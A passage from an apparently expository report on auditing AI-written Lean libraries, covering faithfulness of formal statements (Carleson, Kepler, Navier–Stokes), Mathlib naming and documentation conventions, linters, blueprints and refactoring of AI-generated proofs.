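Human projects also prove something other than the textbook theorem, usually for good reasons. Carleson showed in 1966 that the Fourier series of a square-integrable function converges to it almost everywhere. The classical theorem that Becker and colleagues formalised covers only continuous functions, a smaller class. They state this restriction plainly, but a reader can't learn it from the Lean theorem's name, `classical_carleson`.

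Another case comes from Flyspeck, Hales's project to prove the Kepler conjecture formally. As Kallel and El Louadi recount, the formal statement bounds the density of a packing inside a ball of radius *r* by π/√18 + *c*/*r* for some constant *c*. In 2017 Scharf pointed out that *c* may depend on the packing, because "for every packing" comes before "there is a constant", whereas the intended statement has one constant for all packings. The formal theorem is therefore weaker than intended, but it still implies Kepler's conjecture, because for any one packing *c*/*r* shrinks to zero as the ball grows, so the limiting density is at most π/√18.

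Kallel and El Louadi turn such cases into a checklist for auditors. They ask whether the quantifiers are in the right order, whether the author has replaced the original claim with a more convenient one, whether local definitions match the standard ones, and whether the statement covers all the intended objects. In the Connes file, for example, the definition of Kazhdan's property (T), one of the conjecture's conditions, covers only Hilbert spaces up to a certain size. An expert has to judge whether this restriction leaves anything out.

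One item on their list is less convincing. Soon after the August release, a critic claimed that OpenAI's groups fail another condition of Connes's conjecture, that every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. The dispute was still open four weeks later, although others had found an apparent error in the critique, which seemed to be machine-written. Kallel and El Louadi treat this as a special kind of mismatch, in which the statement includes the condition, but the lemmas used to prove it may not apply to these groups. But they also find that the statement defines the condition in the standard way. If so, the kernel has already checked that OpenAI's groups satisfy it, and would have rejected a lemma that did not apply. For the objection to hold, the critic would have to find a fault in some other definition or in the kernel.

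### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes translation

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) criticize AI translation in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, which concerns OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. They distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalization. In the first, the formal theorem is already fixed and faithful, and the AI system only has to turn a written proof into Lean. In the second, it has to translate a whole text while preserving the meaning of every definition, theorem and argument. They argue that success at the first, easier task is not evidence that the written proof is correct.

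They demonstrate this with the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorises the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted it, but the written proof was still wrong. The argument changed because a system that revises its text until Lean accepts it has no incentive to preserve the original argument, and if the original is wrong, it has to find another.

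Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in the Navier–Stokes proof, but no error. Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of the solution to an auxiliary equation by the first *m* + 4 derivatives of the function on its right-hand side. The closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, because the two proofs sum different infinite series and the one in Lean requires an extra derivative. Elsewhere the paper bounds an integral involving the pressure by a quantity that depends only on the size of the velocity near a given region. The Lean version also involves the velocity's gradient and uses a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof, and that the written proof needs ordinary peer review.

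None of this weakens the final theorem. The rest of the proof compiles on top of the weaker lemma, so the extra derivative evidently did no harm. OpenAI describes the contents of its code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, as formalisations of the papers' results. For every positive viscosity, the code proves the two versions of the official prize problem in which solutions break down, one in the whole of space and one for periodic flows. Someone who wants to know whether smooth solutions can break down needs to read that statement and the definitions it depends on. Bastounis and colleagues concede as much when they write that the Lean code "merely tells us that the theorem is correct", though this is a substantial result for a problem that had been open for decades.

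Their argument is stronger for anyone who wants something else from the paper. A mathematician who cites Lemma 8.6 with *m* + 4 derivatives is relying on a proof that no computer has checked. Claims outside the formal theorem are also unchecked. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that a space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere must also have its smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean theorem establishes that a counterexample exists, which is enough to settle the conjecture. The accompanying papers also claim that there are infinitely many, which the formal theorem does not cover. The Lean proof also uses a different argument from the lead paper.

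When the argument itself matters, people can compare formal and written proofs directly. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) does this for Euclid's *Elements*. Part of its scoring scheme measures, from 0 to 5, how far a formal proof relies on the same earlier results as Euclid's. A proof can score 0 on this scale and still be a valid proof of a faithful statement.

In a library, the distinction between final and intermediate results is less clear. Any lemma may be the one somebody else needs, so its statement can matter as much to that user as the main theorem's. The user can rely on the Lean version of Lemma 8.6, which has *m* + 5 derivatives, but will make mistakes if they know the lemma only from a paper that gives *m* + 4.

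Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate faithfully in every case. Their example is a textbook that defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which a certain polynomial equation has no solution, sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1), and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every natural number, then *n* and *r* do not exist. A faithful translator would have to determine whether they exist, and doing this for all such equations is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case.

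The theorem is right, but it has little bearing on the quality of translation in practice. A human translator would also fail on the texts it concerns, whose authors have not shown that the objects they define exist. A careful translator could state the existence of *n* as a hypothesis and leave the proof to the author.

Their example shows how easily Lean can hide the problem. They take the equation *x* + *y* = *n*, which always has a solution, and define *n* in Lean with `sInf`, Mathlib's function for the smallest element of a set. For an empty set of natural numbers, `sInf` returns 0, so Lean sets *r* = 1 and accepts the theorem about a number that should not exist. An auditor has to know conventions like this one and subtraction that stops at zero, and should ask for a proof that the set is not empty.

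### Gaining confidence in a definition

The obvious method is to have an expert read the definition. Liehr and colleagues say that learning to read Lean takes far less time than learning to write proofs in it. They trained their own research community with a game in which they asked a language model for two Lean versions of the same theorem, one with a subtle error, and tried to spot the flawed one.

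Readers should spend their time on definitions rather than proof scripts. Adams shows an extract from the Flyspeck proof in his article, then reveals six pages later that he doctored it so that HOL Light accepts a false theorem. He therefore recommends rerunning the project, exporting the proof to a second system that the auditor trusts, and inspecting only the display settings, the axioms, the final theorem and its definitions in that system.

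Adams tried such an audit on the main part of Flyspeck. Exporting the proof took about seven hours, and replaying it in HOL Zero, a small proof assistant built for checking, took about six. The audit found that no axioms had been added. But the final theorem rested on assumptions that other parts of the project were meant to prove, and Adams did not review these assumptions because some of them expand into enormous expressions. Adams had also worked on Flyspeck, and acknowledged that the audit was therefore not independent.

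AI systems that check formal statements can miss the mistakes made by the systems that wrote them. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote the reaction of Lean users. For one of the books, Meta's paper reported that 56 per cent of the target statements had been formalised. Jack McCarthy went through them and could not find one without a fatal error. This is a single book, and models have improved since. Common benchmarks would have given little warning of the problem. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests of theorem proving start from fixed formal statements, so they do not measure whether a model can write a faithful one.

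Kallel and El Louadi believe that no tool can ever take over this judgement. Checking mechanically that a formal statement matches an informal question requires a formal version of the question, and somebody then has to decide whether that version is right. This argument rules out a proof of faithfulness, but a good AI reviewer could still provide useful evidence. The argument is also compatible with Pollack's hope that once mathematicians have agreed on formal definitions of the basic notions, they can state new conjectures in those terms from the start. People would then have to make the judgement once for each basic definition rather than for every theorem.

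The simplest formal evidence for a definition is a test lemma, a small fact that ought to hold if the definition is right. For the toy library, one would prove that 2 is prime and that 1 and 4 are not. If the author had forgotten the condition 2 ≤ *p*, the test for 1 would fail. If the notation for divisibility were the wrong way round, the test for 2 would fail. Such lemmas take little effort to write, and an AI system can produce hundreds of them, but they test a definition only at the points somebody thought of.

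A uniqueness theorem is much stronger. The real numbers, for example, are the only complete ordered field, up to a relabelling of the elements. If a library constructs a number system unreadably but proves that it is a complete ordered field, nobody has to read the construction. The reader still has to understand "complete", "ordered" and "field", but these are usually simpler and already in Mathlib. A proof that a new definition agrees with an existing one in Mathlib also makes it unnecessary to read the new one. With such proofs, auditors could skip some of the 218 definitions in OpenAI's August release, wherever Mathlib already has the notion.

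Becker and colleagues tested their new definitions with a known corollary. Their most general theorem concerns abstract spaces and needs many new definitions, while the corollary, a classical theorem about continuous functions, needs only one definition beyond Mathlib. They derived the corollary from the general machinery, which would hardly be possible if the new definitions were badly wrong. They rightly call this "some evidence", since a definition that worked for the real line but excluded every other interesting space would also pass. So they also collected everything that the main theorems depend on in one 170-line file and used comparator to confirm that the project proves the statements in it. About a quarter of those lines are due to go into Mathlib, where reviewers will look at them again.

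Nobody has yet done this reading for the classification of finite simple groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Tau Ceti's definitions of the sporadic groups, and he considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes. If the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, accidentally described another group, the real Monster would be a finite simple group missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and Axiom's system could not have proved it.

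But a list can also be too broad. If one of the definitions accidentally admitted every simple group above a certain size, the claim that all finite simple groups are on the list would have little content and be much easier to prove. A proof of the classification would not reveal this error. To catch it, someone must either read the 5,600 lines or prove that each sporadic entry describes exactly one group, up to relabelling, and that this group has the known number of elements.

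## Names and documentation

An auditor with 5,600 lines of definitions to read uses names and docstrings, the natural-language descriptions attached to declarations, to navigate them. The kernel checks neither, so both can be wrong in a library whose proofs are all correct. If someone renamed `IsPrime` to `IsOdd` in the previous section's toy library, the kernel would still accept every proof.

### How Mathlib names a theorem

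Mathlib's naming guide is meant to let users guess what a theorem is called. The name begins with the conclusion, worded using a fixed dictionary: `add` for +, `mul` for multiplication, `lt` for <, `le` for ≤. If the conclusion alone would be ambiguous, the author adds hypotheses, each after the word `of`, in the order the theorem takes them. The three examples below omit types and proofs and show the hypotheses in brackets, followed by the conclusion.

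```
theorem lt_of_lt_of_le (h₁ : a < b) (h₂ : b ≤ c) : a < c
theorem mul_nonpos_of_nonneg_of_nonpos (h₁ : 0 ≤ a) (h₂ : b ≤ 0) : a * b ≤ 0
theorem le_of_forall_gt (h : ∀ c, a < c → b < c) : b ≤ a
```

In `lt_of_lt_of_le`, the first `lt` is the conclusion, *a* < *c*, and the `lt` and `le` after each `of` are the hypotheses. Names contain no variables, so the reader has to infer them. The natural way to get a strict inequality from a strict and a weak one is to chain them, as in *a* < *b* and *b* ≤ *c*.

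The longest name uses the abbreviations `nonneg` for "at least 0" and `nonpos` for "at most 0". A product is at most 0 if its left factor is at least 0 and its right factor is at most 0.

`le_of_forall_gt` is harder to interpret. Mathlib almost always writes < rather than > in its statements, so authors can use `gt` in a name as a hint about the order of the arguments. Here it shows that the varying quantity, *c*, is on the right. The theorem is that *b* ≤ *a* if *b* < *c* for every *c* greater than *a*. The name omits the condition *b* < *c*, so a reader must look for it in the statement.

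Naming conventions also let people guess a lemma's name from its statement. Suppose someone needs to prove *a* + *b* < *c* from *a* ≤ 0 and *b* < *c*. The conclusion gives `add_lt`, the hypotheses give `of_nonpos` and `of_lt`, and `add_lt_of_nonpos_of_lt` is in Mathlib. A person who takes the hypotheses in the other order arrives at `add_lt_of_lt_of_nonpos`, which also exists and covers the sum *b* + *a*. Typing `add_lt_of_` into an editor brings up both. Lean's *Standard library naming conventions* recommends guessing correctly as the easiest way to find a result, faster than using more sophisticated search tools.

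Lemma names in Lean put the conclusion first because someone in the middle of a proof knows the goal and is looking for a lemma that yields it. Buzzard gave roughly this reason in a Lean community discussion in 2024 and credited it to Jeremy Avigad. Lean did not always name lemmas this way. The early commit *change strong order pair, adopt new naming conventions* replaced `eq_le_trans`, which lists only the hypotheses *a* = *b* and *b* ≤ *c*, with `le_of_eq_of_le`, which also gives the conclusion.

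Capitalization also indicates what kind of thing a name refers to. Types and propositions such as `IsPrime` begin with a capital, functions such as `toNat` do not, and theorems use lower case with underscores. When `IsEven` appears inside the name of a theorem, it becomes `isEven`. The example at the start of this report, `isEven_double`, should be `isEven_add_self` under these rules, because its statement contains *n* + *n* and no function called `double`.

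The scheme has acknowledged limits. Names cannot show where the brackets go in a compound expression, or that a variable occurs twice, so *a* + *b* − *b* = *a* could be either `add_sub_self` or `add_sub_cancel`. Lean's guide for its standard library has very few hard rules and offers no algorithm for choosing a good name. A program can therefore check how a name is spelled, but it has no complete rule for checking whether the name suits what it refers to.

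Other libraries follow different naming conventions. Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about concurrent programs, uses suffix codes. If `foo` is an "if and only if" lemma, `foo_1` is its forward direction and `foo_2` its backward direction, while `foo_L` is a version for plain equality. Someone who knows `foo` and the codes can guess the names of its variants, but an outsider can't tell what the codes mean. Mathlib needs no separate lemmas for the two directions, because a user can append `.mp` or `.mpr` to the name of any such theorem. seL4's *Naming Conventions*, for Isabelle proofs about an operating system, rule out numbered names such as `foo_5`, though some older material does not comply yet. The convention in IsarMathLib, a mathematical library for Isabelle, is to use whole words, such as `Integers` instead of `int`.

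Even careful people get names wrong. The Mathlib commit *rename one lemma, remove more @s* changed `div_lt_div_iff'` to `mul_inv_lt_mul_inv_iff'`, because the lemma is about products with inverses and contains no division sign. The commit description gives the lemma with ≤, although both names contain `lt`, which stands for <. Since the commit changed no statements, this is probably a slip in the description. The slip had no effect on the library, and no automatic check would have found it.

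Machine-written names look conventional. Asher and Pellegrino put the share of "ad hoc names" at 1 per cent in Mathlib and between 0 and 4 per cent in the four AI-written libraries. They do not define the term, and their figures do not measure whether conventional names match the statements they label.

### What Mathlib requires authors to explain

Mathlib's documentation rules cover whole files as well as single declarations. The Lean community's *Documentation style*, which dates from the older Lean 3, requires every file to open with a module docstring. This contains a title and a summary, then sections for the main definitions and theorems, new notation, design decisions, references and search keywords. References point to a shared bibliography, and the documentation website turns them into links. The template in the community's current *Library Style Guidelines* still has this form,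 with a line of explanation for each main result.

Every definition and major theorem also needs a docstring that conveys its mathematical meaning. Under the Lean 3 rules, docstrings are "allowed to lie slightly about the actual implementation". Their example is the *p*-adic valuation, which counts how often a prime *p* divides a number. For *p* = 2, the valuation of 12 is 2 and that of 3/8 is −3. The docstring explains this in two sentences and skips the technical machinery in the code. It does mention that the valuation of 0 is 0 in this library, whereas most mathematicians would call it infinite. This is the most valuable sentence for an auditor, since such conventions are easy to miss in the code. But because docstrings may simplify, an auditor cannot treat them as the definitions themselves.

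In 2019 the Lean community agreed that ordinary lemmas need no docstring, and left reviewers to decide which theorems are important enough to require one. Van Doorn, Ebner and Lewis (2020), in *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics*, defend the rule by arguing that theorems are in a sense self-documenting, because other code can use only a theorem's statement, and the statement fully describes its content. By contrast, knowing that a definition maps natural numbers to natural numbers gives a reader almost no idea what it does. They also thought that writing and maintaining descriptions of so many simple lemmas would take more effort than it was worth.

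The argument that a theorem's statement explains itself holds only for readers who already know the definitions it uses. A reader who has not looked up the meaning of `<` for prime numbers does not know what `no_largest_prime` establishes, even though the name looks self-explanatory. The argument that describing every lemma takes too much work has weakened since 2020, because an AI system can describe thousands of lemmas quickly, though someone still has to check the descriptions. IsarMathLib, by contrast, asks for a comment before every definition and theorem, even if the comment is short and imprecise.

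Most people read this documentation on web pages that a program generates from the compiled library. Van Doorn and colleagues explain that the page shows each declaration's full name, statement, any docstring and a link to the source code. For a type class (a kind of structure, such as "group"), it also lists the instances. The statement always matches the library, but the docstring is only what the author typed. By default the page hides implicit arguments, which Lean infers, so an auditor should expand them.

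Mathlib uses library notes to explain decisions that affect dozens of files and have no natural place in any of them. Each note has a name, and any docstring can refer to it. One note explains in what order Lean should try instances, and why.

### What linters check

In May 2020 Mathlib had about 42,000 declarations and 85 contributors, and its growth threatened to overwhelm the maintainers. Van Doorn and colleagues wrote a set of linters, programs that flag breaches of style or design rules, to take over routine checks. Each linter takes a declaration and returns either nothing or an error message. Continuous integration ran them on the whole library for every pull request.

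A missing docstring on a definition was the most common linter error that CI caught. Another linter looked for repeated parts in names, such as `list.list.reverse`, which arise when an author pastes a full name where Lean adds the prefix automatically. Others reported hypotheses that a theorem never uses and statements written with > instead of <. A check on simplification lemmas, which Lean applies automatically to rewrite expressions, found more than a hundred that could never take effect. Authors could exempt a declaration from a particular test by marking it `nolint`.

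Mathlib later added tests for whole files too. Its *linting for copyright, imports, module docstrings, line length* made CI check for missing module docstrings, and the developers put existing failures on a list of exceptions instead of fixing them all at once. A contributor later wrote module docstrings "to make the linter happier", as Mathlib's *add module docstrings* puts it, for a few files that nobody imported any more.

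By 2025 the collection had grown to 53 linters, according to Baanen and colleagues. Thirty-six, including ten from other packages, check each command as soon as the author writes it. The other 17 run on the finished library, which suits tests that depend on many declarations at once. Some of the 2020 linters had become unnecessary because Lean 4 rejects the mistakes they detected.

Two of Mathlib's newer linters check documentation. *The "header" linter* checks that a file has its copyright notice, imports and module docstring in the right order. *The "DocString" style linter* checks formatting and warns about empty docstrings. Tightening such rules takes work even when nobody objects to them. In August 2025 a member of the Lean community counted at least 2,500 docstrings that would need changing for one formatting rule, and thought this would happen only with automated help.

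A few linters detect problems related to meaning. A warning about an unused hypothesis can reveal that a theorem is more general than its author thought. Baanen and colleagues describe a prototype that warns about subtraction of natural numbers when nothing in the context rules out the result being truncated to zero. But none of these programs compares a docstring with the declaration below it. They can check that a docstring exists, contains text and has the right format. Checking whether the text is true would require interpreting English as well as Lean. A docstring consisting only of the word "Lemma" would pass a test for missing or empty text.

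### A true lemma with a false description

The following lemma would pass the kernel and the documentation linters:

```
/-- Subtracting `b` from `a` and then adding `b` back gives `a`. -/
theorem sub_add_self (a b : Nat) : a ≤ a - b + b := by omega
```

The theorem states that *a* ≤ *a* − *b* + *b*, and its proof uses `omega`, a tactic for simple arithmetic with whole numbers. The statement is true. If *b* is at most *a*, the two sides are equal. If *b* is larger, the subtraction stops at zero and the right-hand side is *b*, which is more than *a*. But the docstring describes an equation instead of an inequality. The name is misleading in the same way. Mathlib names usually omit `eq`, so an experienced reader will take `sub_add_self` to mean *a* − *b* + *b* = *a*. Under the naming guide, the name should be something like `le_sub_add`.

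Suppose an auditor is reading a definition elsewhere in the library that shifts an index *a* down by *b* and later back up by *b*. The auditor knows that subtraction stops at zero in Lean and wants to check that the double shift is harmless. They search for `sub_add`, find the lemma, and hover over its name to read the docstring, which mentions no exceptions. The lemma also has a complete proof and a clean axiom report, so the auditor concludes that the shift always returns the original index and approves the definition. But with *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, the index goes from 3 to 0 and then to 5.

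The mistake affects only people and any AI systems that search by description. A later proof that tried to use the lemma as an equation would fail, because the kernel uses the lemma's formal statement, not its docstring. A false docstring is therefore less dangerous to a library's theorems than a false definition, but it can remain indefinitely because it never causes anything to break. In this example the auditor could have noticed the ≤ sign. If a statement rested on several hundred unfamiliar definitions, most readers would have to trust the description.

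An automatic check on docstrings has to turn the English back into a formula and test the formula. In *Beyond Correctness*, Jiang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) present DocAuth, which does this for functions in the library of the proof assistant ACL2. A language model proposes properties of a function, and the system writes sentences about those that pass its tests. It then recovers a formal property from each sentence and tests that property before publishing the sentence. Applied to `sub_add_self`, the same procedure would recover *a* − *b* + *b* = *a* and find that it fails for *a* = 3 and *b* = 5.

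Jiang and colleagues mainly wanted to detect a subtler fault, documentation that is true but uninformative. One of their examples is a function that encodes a list of characters in Base64, a standard way of writing data as text. A sentence saying that the function returns a list of characters is true, but it adds nothing to the declared return type. To detect such sentences, DocAuth replaces the function with an unknown one of the same type and tries to prove the stated property again. If the proof still succeeds, the sentence applies to every function of that type. "Encoding the empty list gives the empty list" passes the test, because a function that always returned a one-character list would violate it.

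For about a third of 150 functions, three language models produced properties that were proved but uninformative. DocAuth raised the share of published sentences that a second model confirmed as informative from 82.9 to 94.7 per cent. Informative sentences help maintainers notice when documentation is out of date. When Jiang and colleagues altered a function without changing its type, 64.8 per cent of the informative properties became false and all the uninformative ones stayed true.

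The results probably carry over only partly to a library like Mathlib. An ACL2 function can be run on sample inputs, which is impossible for many definitions in abstract mathematics. Recovering a formula from a sentence is also autoformalization on a small scale, so it can fail in the ways the previous section described.

### Documentation written by machines

*Formalization of Harder-Narasimhan Theory* (Yuan, 2026) describes using AI to write docstrings for a Lean project, which formalises a theory of how certain geometric objects break uniquely into simpler pieces. Yuan wrote most of the Lean by hand but had GPT-5.3-Codex write the first round of docstrings, giving it a written prompt and the research paper the project is based on. The comments got worse in long sessions because the model tended to stop following some of the prompt's requirements. After more rounds of refinement and manual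 correction, Yuan judged the documentation only satisfactory.

For a later version of the project, Yuan used Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra and supplied Mathlib's style guide for docstrings. Yuan found the results significantly better but still reviewed them for accuracy against the Lean code and the paper. This is one author's impression, without figures. The models, the instructions and the code had all changed, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. The decline in the first round still matters for large libraries, because a session that documents a hundred thousand declarations is much longer than any of Yuan's. A reviewer who samples only the first few files could miss the decline.

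In the second round, Yuan required that docstrings not cite theorem numbers from the paper, since a revision could change them. A separate branch of the project keeps the paper's numbering and puts definitions, statements and proofs in different files so that people can read them alongside the paper.

The Stacks Project gives each definition, lemma and section a permanent four-character tag. Axiom's Lean library for the project, which AI agents wrote, uses these tags to avoid the problem of changing numbers. Axiom reports that the tags appear throughout the library's 16 million lines and link every declaration to the original text.

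For an auditor, such a link has an advantage over a docstring. If an AI system has misunderstood a definition, its docstring is likely to repeat the mistake, so the code and the docstring agree but are both wrong. The tag leads to a text that mathematicians wrote independently of the Lean code, so the auditor can compare the code with it.

The links are coarse, however. The Stacks project's *Statistics* page lists 21,390 tags, of which about 14,800 belong to definitions, lemmas, propositions and theorems, and there are more than 1,000 lines of Lean for each of these. Many declarations must therefore share a tag, and a reader who follows the link from an auxiliary lemma will often find no matching sentence. Tags can also go out of use. In 2021 a member of the Lean community found about 100 lines of deprecated tags, some for equations that a better proof had made unnecessary.

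A tag can also be wrong. According to Mathlib's *The stacks and kerodon attributes*, an author attaches a tag to a declaration by giving the tag and, optionally, a comment, and the parser accepts any four digits or capital letters. It would therefore also accept the tag of a neighbouring lemma. To catch that mistake, someone has to open the tag's page and read it.

Some projects record that somebody has done this reading. *GenLimitLib* (2026), an AI-assisted library on a branch of learning theory, has guides to the papers it covers, a card for each mathematical claim and a card for each Lean declaration. Its basic audit compares a Lean theorem's assumptions and conclusions with those in the paper, and a more demanding audit also compares the algorithms. Later readers can see which declarations were audited and at which level.

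### Blueprints

A blueprint is a written outline of a proof in which each definition and theorem links to its formal counterpart. Most Lean projects with a blueprint use Patrick Massot's program leanblueprint. Users write the outline in LaTeX and add a few commands. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) lists them in its instructions to AI agents: `\lean` gives the name of the Lean declaration, `\uses` lists the results that an item depends on, and `\leanok` marks the item as formalised. The program uses these commands to draw a graph in which each item is a node that changes colour as the work progresses.

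The graph lets people work on one lemma without understanding the whole proof. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points to the formal proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, where Terence Tao and others used a blueprint to divide the work among many contributors, including non-experts. The graph also shows an auditor which results matter and how they fit together, which a long list of declarations does not.

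But people have to keep the outline and the code in agreement, and the two drift apart. In *LeanArchitect*, Zhu, Monticone and colleagues (2026) have authors attach the informal text to each declaration in the Lean files. Their program then works out the dependencies and the state of each proof from the code. When they converted five projects, they found errors in the handwritten blueprints. The blueprint for Carleson's theorem included a result that the proof did not use, since the Lean code relied on a related result instead. The one for Brownian motion listed a result as unused when other results depended on it.

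Automatic dependency graphs can also expose a bad statement. In a project on prime numbers, Tao noticed from an isolated node in the graph that an AI-generated proof of one lemma did not depend on any of the lemmas around it. The lemma's statement was valid Lean but did not have the intended meaning. The kernel cannot catch theorems that claim too little, but the graph can help people find them. If a proof uses none of the results that people thought necessary, somebody should reread the statement.

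*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* warns that a blueprint node marked complete may link to a weakened version of the theorem, or to a helper that assumes unproved results. The project's CI therefore runs two scripts. One checks that every Lean declaration named in the blueprint exists. The other searches the declarations behind completed nodes for suspicious words in names and hypotheses, and for the marker "Unfaithful:" in docstrings. If it finds any outside a list of approved exceptions, the build fails and a person has to review them. The marker lets a machine flag statements known to be unfaithful, but an author who does not realise that a statement is unfaithful will not add it.

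AI systems now write blueprints too. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) has a model plan a proof as a graph and attach an explanation to each node. Its software rejects any node without a natural-language statement, but this again checks only that some text exists. When one system writes both the blueprint and the Lean code, the blueprint is still a useful guide to the proof, but it is much weaker as independent evidence that the Lean statements are faithful.

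Blueprints also explain how a proof fits together better than they explain why anyone would expect it to work. In *A Modern Reorganization of Mathematics*, Dong, Guan and colleagues (2026) find AI-generated proofs painful to read because they give correct steps without the motivation. They have built a website that presents a proof of the Weil conjectures (which concern the number of solutions of equations over finite number systems) at several levels of detail, from the analogies behind the proof to the full argument. They concede that analogies are easy to get wrong, which is one reason mathematicians seldom publish them.

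## Reusable lemmas, definitions and refactoring

An author has to decide what the pieces of a library are before describing them with names, docstrings and blueprints. The kernel accepts a proof whether it is a single block of 500 lines or twenty short lemmas. The difference matters to anyone auditing the argument, and even more to anyone who wants to reuse part of it.

### Generality and interfaces

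In a good library, authors prove each fact once, in a form general enough for most of its uses, and other people can use it without reading the proof. `isEven_double`, for example, covers every natural number. Mathlib defines `Even` for any type with addition, so the same lemmas can apply to integers and polynomials. But someone who only wants a fact about natural numbers then has to recognise it in a statement about an arbitrary type `α`.

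A definition also needs an interface (API), meaning the basic results that let other code use it without unfolding it. For `IsEven`, these might be that 0 is even, that the sum of two even numbers is even, and that exactly one of *n* and *n* + 1 is even. If an author later changes the definition from *a* = *r* + *r* to *a* = 2*r* and proves these lemmas again, every proof that uses only the lemmas still works, but proofs that unfold the definition may fail.

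Asher and Pellegrino trace this idea to the software engineer David Parnas, who argued in 1972 that each module of a program should hide one design decision behind a small interface. Their example is the real numbers, which Mathlib constructs from Cauchy sequences. Outside a few files, Mathlib uses only results such as the field axioms and completeness, so its maintainers could replace the construction without rewriting calculus.

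A theorem's statement is automatically its interface, because other code depends only on the statement. An ugly proof therefore does much less harm to a library than an awkward definition. But an intermediate fact inside a proof has no interface, because nothing outside the proof can refer to it.

### From inline facts to named lemmas

In Lean, the keyword `have` introduces such an inline fact. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Refactor*, give an AI-written example from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. The 1971 problem asks for all polynomials *P* such that *P*(0) = 0 and *P*(*x*² + 1) = *P*(*x*)² + 1 for every *x*. The only one is *P*(*x*) = *x*. In simplified form, the main part of the proof looks like this:

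```
theorem eq_X (P : Polynomial ℝ) (h0 : P.eval 0 = 0)
    (h : ∀ x : ℝ, P.eval (x ^ 2 + 1) = P.eval x ^ 2 + 1) :
    P = Polynomial.X := by
  let a : ℕ → ℝ := …
  have nonneg : ∀ n, 0 ≤ a n := …
  have increasing : ∀ n, a n < a (n + 1) := …
  have fixed : ∀ n, P.eval (a n) = a n := …
  …
```

The sequence *a* starts at 0, and each later term is the square of the previous one plus 1, which gives 0, 1, 2, 5, 26 and so on. The proof shows that the terms are never negative, that they keep increasing, and that *P* leaves each one unchanged. The last claim follows by induction, because *P*(0) = 0 and *P*(*a*) = *a* implies *P*(*a*² + 1) = *a*² + 1. Since the terms are all different, the polynomial *P*(*x*) − *x* has infinitely many roots, so it is zero.

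An inline fact can use anything that comes before it in the proof. To find out what `increasing` depends on, a reader has to go through its proof line by line. Fu and colleagues' system moved the three facts into separate lemmas, again simplified here:

```
lemma seq_nonneg (a : ℕ → ℝ) (ha0 : a 0 = 0)
    (ha : ∀ n, a (n + 1) = a n ^ 2 + 1) (n : ℕ) : 0 ≤ a n := …
lemma seq_strictMono (a : ℕ → ℝ)
    (ha : ∀ n, a (n + 1) = a n ^ 2 + 1)
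    (hnonneg : ∀ n, 0 ≤ a n) (n : ℕ) : a n < a (n + 1) := …
lemma eval_seq_eq_seq (P : Polynomial ℝ) (a : ℕ → ℝ)
    (ha0 : a 0 = 0) (ha : ∀ n, a (n + 1) = a n ^ 2 + 1)
    (h0 : P.eval 0 = 0)
    (h : ∀ x : ℝ, P.eval (x ^ 2 + 1) = P.eval x ^ 2 + 1)
    (n : ℕ) : P.eval (a n) = a n := …
```

In the main proof, each `have` is now a single line citing a lemma. The reader can check each lemma separately and see all its assumptions. For example, *P* doesn't appear in `seq_strictMono`, so the proof that the sequence increases doesn't depend on the polynomial.

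The list of assumptions also reveals a flaw. `seq_strictMono` requires the terms to be non-negative, but *x* < *x*² + 1 holds for every real number, because *x*² − *x* + 1 = (*x* − ½)² + ¾. The proof needs `seq_nonneg` only to supply this unnecessary assumption, so one shorter and more general lemma can replace both:

```
lemma lt_sq_add_one (x : ℝ) : x < x ^ 2 + 1 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (2 * x - 1)]
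```

A linter that looks for unused hypotheses would have missed this, because the AI-written proof does use the hypothesis.

The refactoring adds three new names, and each lemma has to repeat the description of the sequence. `seq_nonneg` is also a poor name, because it looks like a fact about sequences in general. Somebody has to choose and maintain each name, and it turns up in other people's searches. This is worthwhile for `lt_sq_add_one`, which could be useful elsewhere, but harder to justify for `eval_seq_eq_seq`, which only makes this one proof easier to read.

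### How AI-written libraries differ from human-written ones

Most audits of AI-written Lean have relied on the judgement of an expert or a language model. Asher and Pellegrino's *Lean Census* instead compares simple statistics over whole libraries. It covers Mathlib, the four AI-written libraries from the first section, and two human-written libraries smaller than Mathlib, CSLib for computer science (49,000 lines) and PhysLib for physics (207,000 lines). They call a library human-written if people review every contribution, even when an AI tool drafted some of it.

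They built each library, recorded which declarations each statement and proof refers to, and split the source code into tokens (single words, numbers and symbols). They also treated Mathlib's 26 top-level areas as separate libraries to see how much human-written code varies. They left out projects devoted to a single theorem, such as Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The results below include Mathlib's Archive and Counterexamples, a collection of one-off proofs that the community writes and reviews outside the main library.

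| Library | Inline claims per theorem | Text in declarations used exactly once | Instances | Private declarations | Theorems with three or more explicit arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 0.21 | 31% | 10.7% | 1.1% | 23% |
| CSLib | 0.31 | 36% | 6.2% | 4.1% | 24% |
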